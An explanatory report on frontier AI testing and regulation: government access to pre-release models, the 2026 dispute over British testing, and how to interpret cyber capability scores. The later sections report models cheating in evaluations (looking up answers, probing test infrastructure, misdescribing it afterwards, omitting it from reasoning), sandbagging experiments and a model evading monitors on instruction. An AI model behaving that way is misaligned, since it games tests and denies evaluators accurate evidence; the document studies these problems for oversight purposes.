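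The AI Office can use its power to test models to investigate whether a company is complying, when documents haven't settled the matter, or to investigate a serious risk across the Union. A developer doesn't have to wait for the Office before launching. The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

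The American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, though they are not required to involve any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

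| Arrangement | Basis | Testing by government | Testing or audit by outsiders | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's early access | Goodwill | Yes, if the company agrees | Not required | Not required |
| CAISI's agreements | Signed voluntary agreement | Yes, while the company keeps to it | Not required | Not required |
| US order and secret framework | Political pressure | Up to 30 days, formally optional | Unknown | Unknown |
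| White House accord | Political pressure | No | Auditor or evaluator hired by the company | Reports to the board |
| EU AI Act and code | Legal duty; signing the code is optional | The AI Office may test, but launch needn't wait | Under the code, with exceptions | Documents and incident reports to regulators |
| California | Legal duty | No | Not required | Published framework, incident reports |
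| New York, from 2027 | Legal duty | No | Not required | Published framework, incident reports |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Legal duty | No | Annual independent audit | Similar to California and New York |

Outside Europe, then, the legally binding arrangements don't include government testing of models, which happens only under non-binding ones. Britain experienced the practical consequences of this in September 2026.

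### The dispute over British access

In June the US government imposed an export ban that barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that people could bypass the models' safeguards. It later lifted the ban. Companies therefore already knew that the government could cut off their foreign customers when it chose to.

On 1 September Anthropic launched the next version as one model in two configurations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 was available for general use, with extra safeguards in biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and was limited to vetted users. Anthropic rated the model's overall hacking ability the strongest of any model it had released.

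On 9 September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) both relayed the story and called this a first for the company. American organisations did get access. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, had ten business days with the model before release and could see its reasoning. But METR was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, not its ability to hack, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

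AISI still had some access to frontier models. Jones reported that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rates as "critical" for cybersecurity, in the week Mythos 5.1 came out. The institute could presumably also have used Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, since it was on general sale. But it had lost the chance to test before launch, as well as access to the version with looser safeguards, which is more useful for learning what a model can do.

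Anthropic gave no direct reason for leaving AISI out. Its launch announcement said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to others. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, which didn't address the question. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the news raised fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier AI.

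On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, both unnamed, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged on the record that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, but his statement doesn't establish who was responsible.

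The unnamed senior official also gave the American reason, which was that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American and that Washington did the same with each new frontier model. A government can reasonably want time to fix its own weak points before a powerful hacking tool spreads. That is a weaker reason for excluding AISI, which would test the model and not pass it on to British companies. The claim that Washington does this with every new frontier model is also hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra, unless American reviewers had already finished with that model.

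Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far, but no named person has confirmed that the request was why Mythos 5.1 never went to AISI. Published reports also don't make clear which other models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all of which the companies had launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's story.

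The request was reportedly for a delay, but a delay can amount to a ban for a pre-release tester. If American reviewers use their full 30 days and the company launches on day 31, AISI gets no early access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed course and that developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times. The next day Narayan publicly confirmed that AISI would keep its access. In a speech in London he said he wanted Britain to be "one of the hardest countries in the world to attack using artificial intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that he said Britain had worked closely with the US on this and that he was "very confident" it would be able to test the latest models.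 He was more careful when asked whether the deal would last, saying, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

So the best evidence for the reversal is a statement by the British minister who had reportedly lobbied for it. AISI's study of misbehaving models, announced on 23 October, offers some further support, because it included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the institute had used both by then. But both had already been released, so the study can't show whether early access had resumed. On 13 October, Conner was still asking whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the reversal may be an exception that the American government could withdraw without telling anyone.

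### The argument for compulsory testing

The September dispute strengthened a case that people had been making for years, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The harm from a dangerous model falls largely on members of the public, who didn't build it and may never have used it.
2. While testing is voluntary, the developer can refuse it.
3. Developers are likeliest to refuse when a test matters most.
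4. So the law should require a test before release.

Few people dispute that the public bears much of the risk. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients suffer. Some people who build the models agree. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years there and at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

The best reply is that delay also harms the public. Defenders want the newest model too, because it finds weaknesses in their software that they can fix, and they have to go without it during the review. The harm depends on how long the review lasts. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft of the June order allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version allows 30.

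By AISI's own timings, 30 days would be enough for its automated tests and a round of manual attacks, but would leave little room for several weeks of expert probing. A 90-day wait could use up about half of closed models' lead over open-weight models in hacking. A 30-day wait would use up much less, and none if the testing ran alongside work the developer had to do anyway. Delay is therefore a strong objection to a long review but a fairly weak one to a short review.

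Developers can currently refuse government testing, and letting them refuse has some advantages. A developer may have good reason to doubt that a tester can keep a model secure, and every extra organisation with access gives thieves another target. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its July incident. If the law had required those tests before any launch, the government would have had to delay every new model or waive the requirement. Compulsory testing also requires a government with enough capacity to do it. CAISI is so small that a legal duty to be tested by it might mostly leave models waiting for tests.

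Parliament and Congress could deal with some of this. A law could set security standards for the testers, fund them properly and let a launch go ahead if they miss a deadline. Britain's harder problem is the limited reach of its laws. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that wouldn't have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. If Britain ordered a company to hand over a model, American export rules might forbid the company to comply. An American law that required testing and allowed the results and access to be shared with allies would probably help AISI more than any British law.

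The claim with the least evidence is that developers refuse testing when it matters most. It is plausible, because a company with an alarming model has the most to lose from a bad report or a late launch. Mythos 5.1 seems to fit, since it was Anthropic's best hacking model so far and the first one AISI didn't get to test. But AISI tested OpenAI's Astra that same week despite its "critical" rating. If Anthropic decided as it did because of the American request, the case instead supports the claim that governments become more possessive as models become more dangerous, which a law that binds only developers wouldn't fix.

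Compulsory testing might also reduce the cooperation testers get now. It would be hard to write into a statute everything that companies now share with AISI, such as safeguard details and models' full reasoning, and a company might have its lawyers work out the legal minimum and send only that. But a law could guarantee a basic test, with the safeguards off and enough time to run it, and leave any further cooperation voluntary. Companies would still have a reason to offer more, because they want to know about their models' weaknesses before criminals do. No government has tried this yet, so how much more they would offer is a guess.

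### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would require frontier labs to assess risks, undergo outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. His proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would also let the government block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

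This would go well beyond a test before launch, because the state could step in while a model is still in training or in use only by the company's own staff, which is when some of the risks now begin. It would also make refusal illegal. It would help AISI only if the law accepted a foreign institute as an outside tester.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that large firms ask for rules because they can afford to follow them and smaller rivals can't. The charge has some merit. A company with thousands of staff can host resident evaluators and wait two months to release a model, while a start-up with one product and a few months' cash may not survive the delay. A wait that applies to every company also tends to preserve the leading companies' advantage.

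The charge is about motive, but a rule can benefit its sponsor and still be right. Lawmakers can also limit the damage by exempting smaller companies, as New York's law does for developers with less than $500 million in revenue, although a small company could still train a dangerous model. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. To Sacks's side, that looks like the incumbents agreeing among themselves. It could equally mean that each company would accept limits only if its rivals had to accept them too, and a law can guarantee that in a way a voluntary accord can't.

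Trump's position makes such a law unlikely soon, though perhaps more likely than before. He has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, but Reuters judged in October that his stance appeared to be shifting, after his task force announced on the 9th that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

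### No British bill yet

Britain has no law requiring developers to give AISI access, and the government is in no hurry to pass one. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). That order makes some sense, because a British law would have little reach over American companies. But an agreement could take years, and until then AISI would depend on the companies' goodwill and Washington's permission.

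A backbench bill would go further than the government wants to. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor and restrict possible precursors. The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present it on 8 September. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Even if this one did, its ban wouldn't oblige an American company to let AISI test a model built in California.

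## What a capability test result means

A model that succeeds in a capability test can do the task with the tools, computing power and target the testers gave it. A failure doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because a capable model can fail if the testers write a poor prompt or stop the test too early.

In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a cyber range that simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute warned that this didn't necessarily make the model bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network. A newer checkpoint of the same model later finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

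A capability score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do, so the model may be capable of more. It is not a lower bound on how often the model succeeds. A model that succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 may have been lucky, and its long-run success rate could be well below 30 per cent. A score may also overstate a model's ability if the successes weren't genuine, for example because the model looked up the answer.

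### Prompts, tools and refusals

A language model by itself only produces text. To test its hacking ability, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes, shows it the results and lets it try again. The same model can score higher with a better scaffold, a clearer prompt, extra training on similar tasks or a different setting for the randomness of its answers. Such changes are part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out as much ability as a well-motivated attacker might. In 2026 it was still using a simple scaffold to track trends over time, and it acknowledges that this lowers success rates.

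Elicitation can also make a score too high. If evaluators adjust a prompt until the model does well on certain tasks and then report its score on those tasks, they have partly fitted the prompt to the answers. AISI avoids this by using separate tasks for adjusting the prompt and for scoring the model.

Refusals can also distort results, because a model may turn down a task that it could easily do and an automatic marker will record a failure. OpenAI corrects for this in some tests by counting refusals as successes, to get what it calls a "conservative upper bound" (quoted in the forum post *GPT-6 Astra*). This assumes that the model would have succeeded every time it refused, which is generous. The post suggests that the correction may explain the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores. Readers who have both the raw and corrected scores can see how much difference the refusals could make.

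### Computing budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that are often shorter than a word, and evaluators usually stop a run once it has used a set number of them. Until late 2025 this cap rarely mattered much, because models got stuck early and more tokens mostly added cost. AISI and the security firm Irregular then tried much larger caps on models released up to and including November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Raising the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens allowed the models to solve a further 8 per cent or so of AISI's tasks.

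Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore helped roughly as much as going from 5 million to 10 million, but took five times as many extra tokens. A run capped at 50 million tokens still cost only about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. An attacker with one target could easily afford that, but it is harder for evaluators, who have to run many tasks several times each.

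AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends plotting a model's success rate against its token budget to judge whether the cap was too tight. If the curve is still rising when the testers stop, the score is a lower bound. If it has levelled off, more computing probably wouldn't have helped, although a better scaffold still might. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it usually can in hacking by seeing whether an attack succeeded.

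A tight token limit lowers scores most on long tasks. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so agents run out of tokens first on the hardest tasks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates an attack on a company network. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

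The token cap also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in expert working time) that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, the estimate was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is probably partly extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it earlier in the year. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizon was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger cap.

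AISI still uses the 2.5 million cap for its long-running trend, although it knows the cap understates what models can do. The cap lets AISI compare new models with old ones and keeps the tasks hard enough to measure anything. AISI reports that even under the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks every time. A perfect score is also only a lower bound on a model's ability, because it doesn't show how much harder the tasks could have been before the model started to fail.

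### Remembered answers and cheating

Models learn from internet text, which may include a test's questions and published solutions. A model can then complete a task by reproducing a memorized solution, even if it lacks the skill the task is meant to test. Evaluators usually guard against this by keeping the tasks private, as AISI does with much of its hacking suite.

A model with internet access can look up the answer during a test. In late 2025 two CAISI researchers, Hamin and Edelman, searched the centre's old test logs for successful cheating. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, they found it in at least 0.3 per cent of logs, where models had searched the web for flags and walkthroughs. On CAISI's internal CVE-Bench they found it in at least 4.8 per cent, where models had crashed the target server by overloading it instead of exploiting the intended weakness, and the automatic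 scoring had counted this as a success.

AISI's broader study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), defined cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The researchers gave five models capture-the-flag tasks and did not prompt them to cheat. A separate language model then read everything each model had written and done, and flagged attempts to cheat. The researchers checked this monitor against cases they had found by hand, but it may still have missed some, so they treat their cheating rates as lower bounds too.

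All five models tried to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs each:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs per model, chance could explain the gaps between neighbours in the table but not the gap between the top and bottom. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thinks the developer's training methods matter more. Models cheated by searching the web for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the testing software for the answer. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model working on it tried to get into AISI's own test infrastructure by running code on an outside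 service, which set off a security alert.

When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. Their written reasoning wasn't reliable evidence either, because it often left out the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI couldn't check this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

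The percentages in the table count attempts, while CAISI's count successes, so the two sets aren't comparable. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated their published scores. Testers often don't have time for this before a launch. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

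A score may not be a lower bound on a model's ability, mainly because the model may have cheated successfully. But a cheating run can still contain useful evidence about hacking. A model that breaks into the testing software has shown real skill, even if it isn't the skill the task was meant to test, and a criminal doesn't have to stay within the scope of an exercise. Copying the flag (the hidden text that proves a task was solved) from a walkthrough on someone's blog doesn't show such skill, because real companies' passwords usually aren't published that way. Evaluators who mark every cheating run as a failure therefore discard some evidence of what the model can do.

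### Models that recognise a test or hold back

A model that recognises a capability test may hold back, which researchers call sandbagging, and its score will then understate what it can do. If the model still performs as well as it can, recognising the test doesn't spoil the score.

When a test measures how a model behaves unprompted, it is a problem if the model recognizes the test, even if it doesn't sandbag. For example, OpenAI planted a tempting second flag in the software around a set of hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get it most of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the set-up was probably easy to spot, and that Astra reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it in at least half of the cases. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI directly examined whether four models could distinguish tests from real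 use.

According to *White Box Control at UK AISI*, AISI also checked its earlier test runs, across many models and tasks, for sandbagging. It found no evidence of it, though some models recognised that they were in a test and some gave "soft refusals". This is mildly reassuring, but the check looked for overt signs, and a model that is good at sandbagging might not leave any.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an AISI experiment that tested how well evaluators could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. It trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not hide their abilities, but the team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract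 suspicion. A second team had to work out which versions were sandbagging.

The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models. The sandbaggers were hard to identify from their answers because the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model, including its mistakes. The probes did better, but the odd habits caused false alarms.

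The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and this time it classified two of the five correctly. Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Showing a sandbagging model a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance in every case. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

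Testers who only want to know what a model can do could train every model a little before testing it, without needing to find out which ones were sandbagging. But AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that many outside testers can't train the models they test. It is also hard to write a perfect demonstration of an open-ended task such as breaking into a network. And the training may work less well on a model that has its own reasons for holding back than on one with a password lock. However, a model that has to reason about when to hold back may reveal that it is doing so in its written reasoning, which the sandbagging models in the experiment couldn't do.

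OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra make it harder to rely on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade their monitors, it could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in evaluations without being detected. Because it was following instructions, the result isn't evidence that Astra sandbags on its own, but it does mean that clean-looking reasoning can no longer rule sandbagging out. OpenAI made a similar point about its behaviour tests six days after the launch, when it added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

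Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, can only lower a score, so it can't explain Astra's high hacking scores but could explain its lower scores elsewhere. *GPT-6 Astra* lowers its estimate of the model's abilities partly because the model made only modest progress on biology tests, but that inference assumes the model was trying.

### What ten runs can show

A model's output is partly random, so the same model can break into a network on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators repeat the test to estimate the success rate, but runs on cyber ranges are long, so evaluators often do only about ten. AISI acknowledged that the samples in its work with Irregular on budgets were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

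The standard way to express the uncertainty is an exact 95 per cent interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. If a model with a true success rate of *p* is tested ten times, the chance that it fails every time is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That chance falls to 2.5 per cent, the usual cut-off on each side, when *p* is about 31 per cent, so ten failures in a row are compatible with a model that succeeds nearly a third of the time. For twelve successes out of twelve, solving *p*¹² = 0.025 gives a minimum true success rate of about 74 per cent. The same method works for results in between, but the calculation adds up the chances of several outcomes.

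| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 in 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 in 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

The last three rows are real results. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint that AISI tested solved The Last Ones in 3 runs out of 10, and the newer one in 6 out of 10. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a harder range, in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)

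Scores of 3 in 10 and then 6 in 10 are weak evidence that the second checkpoint is more capable, even though the success rate doubled. If the two checkpoints were equally good, their nine successes could have fallen on any of the twenty runs, which gives 167,960 equally likely arrangements. In 62,120 of these, the split is at least as uneven as three to six. Fisher's exact test therefore gives about a 37 per cent probability that a gap at least this large would occur by chance (p ≈ 0.37), whereas scientists conventionally look for less than 5 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would have needed nearly 50 runs of each checkpoint.

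The newer checkpoint may well be better, but the two success rates alone are weak evidence of that. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one had not. AISI also records how many of an attack's steps a model completes on average, which gives more information about each run than pass or fail.

Showing that a model rarely succeeds at a task takes even more trials. A tester would need 72 failures in a row to show, by the same standard, that the model's success rate is below 5 per cent. Ten failures are far too few to call a model incapable of a task that matters.

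An attacker who can retry may not care about the exact success rate. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and even at 7 per cent the chance is about half. These figures assume that no attempt affects another. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, which would make later attempts harder. Runs can affect each other even in a test, as in AISI's July incident, when agents reused accounts that an agent in an earlier run had left for them.

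All of these intervals describe one model on one range. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy twelve times is like asking a locksmith to open the same lock twelve times. It shows that the locksmith can reliably open that lock, but it is a sample of one for estimating how many other locks they could open. If Zero Energy were a company network picked at random, one success would be compatible with a model that could break into between 2.5 and 100 per cent of such networks. In fact, AISI designed it. Testing the model on twelve different networks would provide much more evidence than twelve runs on one, though the networks would also cost much more to build.

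### From a cyber range to a real network

AISI's early ranges were easier to attack than many real networks. The model started inside the network, so it didn't have to get past the outer defences, and AISI had told it to attack. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the ranges lacked the defensive tools that many companies install. The model also wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that it couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

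Whether a simulated network includes defenders could matter a lot, because breaking in and staying hidden are separate skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded every time in simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, which a test without defenders would have missed, it scored 52 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51.

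A test network with planted weaknesses also differs from a real target because the attacker can count on there being a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI removed this advantage from Zero Energy and gave the network stronger security controls. But Thesis9 notes that the network still had no security team watching it, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

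Other differences make a test harder than a real attack, so the model can look less dangerous than it is. A criminal group can choose the worst-protected of a thousand companies, while a model in a cyber range has to attack the target it is given. Outside the test, people can also help a model when it gets stuck, buy stolen passwords for it and improve its tools over months.

### From capability to risk

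GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that sceptics have used this to argue that people should worry less about Mythos. One launch without a disaster is weak evidence about rare disasters, just as ten failed runs are weak evidence about a rare success. But the sceptics are right that a hacking score doesn't measure harm. A capable model causes harm only if attackers can get it, some of them want to use it for attacks, their targets are weak enough, and the safeguards fail. In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that it couldn't turn test results into risk assessments without carefully modelling such steps.

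Attackers may not have access to the tested model. A developer can restrict it to a few vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Attackers could still steal the weights or a customer's login, and if other developers catch up, the restriction only delays attackers' access to similar capabilities. That delay may be about half a year, judging by the gap in hacking ability that AISI measured between open-weight and closed models.

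Many people who could misuse a model have no intent to, and most criminals want money more than they want to black out a city. A highly skilled group that wants to cause damage may be able to do so without AI, so the model would add little. Evaluators can study how much a model adds by comparing people who use it with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. Attacks can also happen without human intent, as in AISI's July incident, when agents attacked real people and organisations although no human had asked them to.

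Defences may stop Astra's attacks. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but its attacks didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI makes what sounds like a stronger claim in describing its "Critical" level, which is that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems". The two statements are compatible if "well-protected" means less than fully hardened. In any case, strong defences at one bank don't protect a hospital running old software, so the risk would disappear only if nearly all targets had strong defences.

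Finally, safeguards may prevent people from using the capabilities a test finds. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, but the public version has them on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had the same 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a better than even chance of getting at least one request through. But a cyberattack needs many answers, and repeated attempts may lead OpenAI to flag the account and restrict it further. The refusal rate also depends on which tricks OpenAI tried, and a determined attacker will look for others. OpenAI released Astra on the day it announced the "Critical" rating, so a great deal depends on that model's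 safeguards.

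## What makes a published result a warning

A capability warning is a published statement by an evaluator that a model can do something dangerous, made so that other people will act on it. A complete warning has four parts:

- a finding, which is what the model did
- the test conditions, including the target, the tools, the computing budget and whether the safeguards were on
- a limit on what follows from the finding
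- advice to someone who is in a position to reduce the danger

Leaving out any part makes the others harder to use. If an evaluator reports only that a model broke into a network, a hospital's head of IT can't tell whether that network resembled the hospital's. If the evaluator adds the conditions but no limit, readers have to work out for themselves how widely the result applies, and most people without a security background will guess. Advice is the easiest part to omit, because evaluators may know little about running a hospital. A report without advice is a research finding that someone else may or may not turn into a warning.

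This is a working definition, and publications meet it to different degrees. It mainly helps distinguish warnings from other statements that appear beside them in the news, often with the same numbers.

### Scores, forecasts, ratings and marketing

A benchmark score is a finding published with some of the conditions under which it was measured. Researchers can use AISI's figure of 73 per cent for Mythos Preview on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, for example, to rank the model against others. A company's security staff can't do much with the figure, because it doesn't show what the model could do to them that one scoring 50 per cent couldn't.

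AISI's work on time horizons comes close to being a forecast, which is a claim about models that don't exist yet. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. The length grows a little under threefold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI explained in May that leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimates for long tasks are less certain, because they rest on six tasks of eight hours or more and AISI has timed few human experts on those.

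AISI wrote that its curve was "not a future prediction", which was prudent because it had had to replace its previous estimate after three months. The trend could still help a finance ministry plan a budget, but it isn't a warning by itself because a company can't use a doubling time to secure its servers. AISI's post about the trend narrowly qualifies as a warning because AISI also used it to report new test results, list their limits and tell organisations to invest in basic security now.

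A risk rating puts a model into a category that the rater defined in advance. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave Astra the top cybersecurity rating in its own framework. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, a model can earn that rating by meeting either of two criteria: finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or attacking hardened systems with only a high-level goal from a user. OpenAI didn't specify which criterion Astra had met.

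The rating served mainly as guidance for OpenAI's own staff. The company restricted the model's network access and tools during development and paused development work outside those restricted environments. A bank that read about the rating would have learned that OpenAI was worried, but not much about which of the bank's own systems to fix.

A marketing claim can look like a warning, because a dangerous ability is also an impressive one. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies in April, some critics dismissed the restriction as a publicity move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's attack testing for that programme, reported that the companies had used the model to find "many thousands" of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, and that some had found twice as many as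 they normally would in a year. The severity ratings were estimates, and Graham's employer was selling the model.

Graham could still be right, because a company can profit from an accurate warning. Motive is therefore a poor guide to whether a claim is true. It is better to check whether the claimant described the test conditions in enough detail for someone else to find a mistake. By that standard, Graham's numbers are weak evidence, and AISI's are stronger because they come with run counts and token budgets.

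The security firm XBOW also tested Mythos Preview. Its ten experts found that the model missed 42 per cent fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55 per cent fewer when it could also read the source code. But they judged that giving an agent built on GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. XBOW described much the same ability as AISI, but its report was a product review because it advised readers on which tool to buy.

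### The April report on Mythos Preview

AISI published its report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after Anthropic announced the model on the 7th. The report is a good example because all four parts are easy to find.

The first finding was Mythos Preview's 73 per cent success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second came from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which runs from looking around the network to taking it over. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

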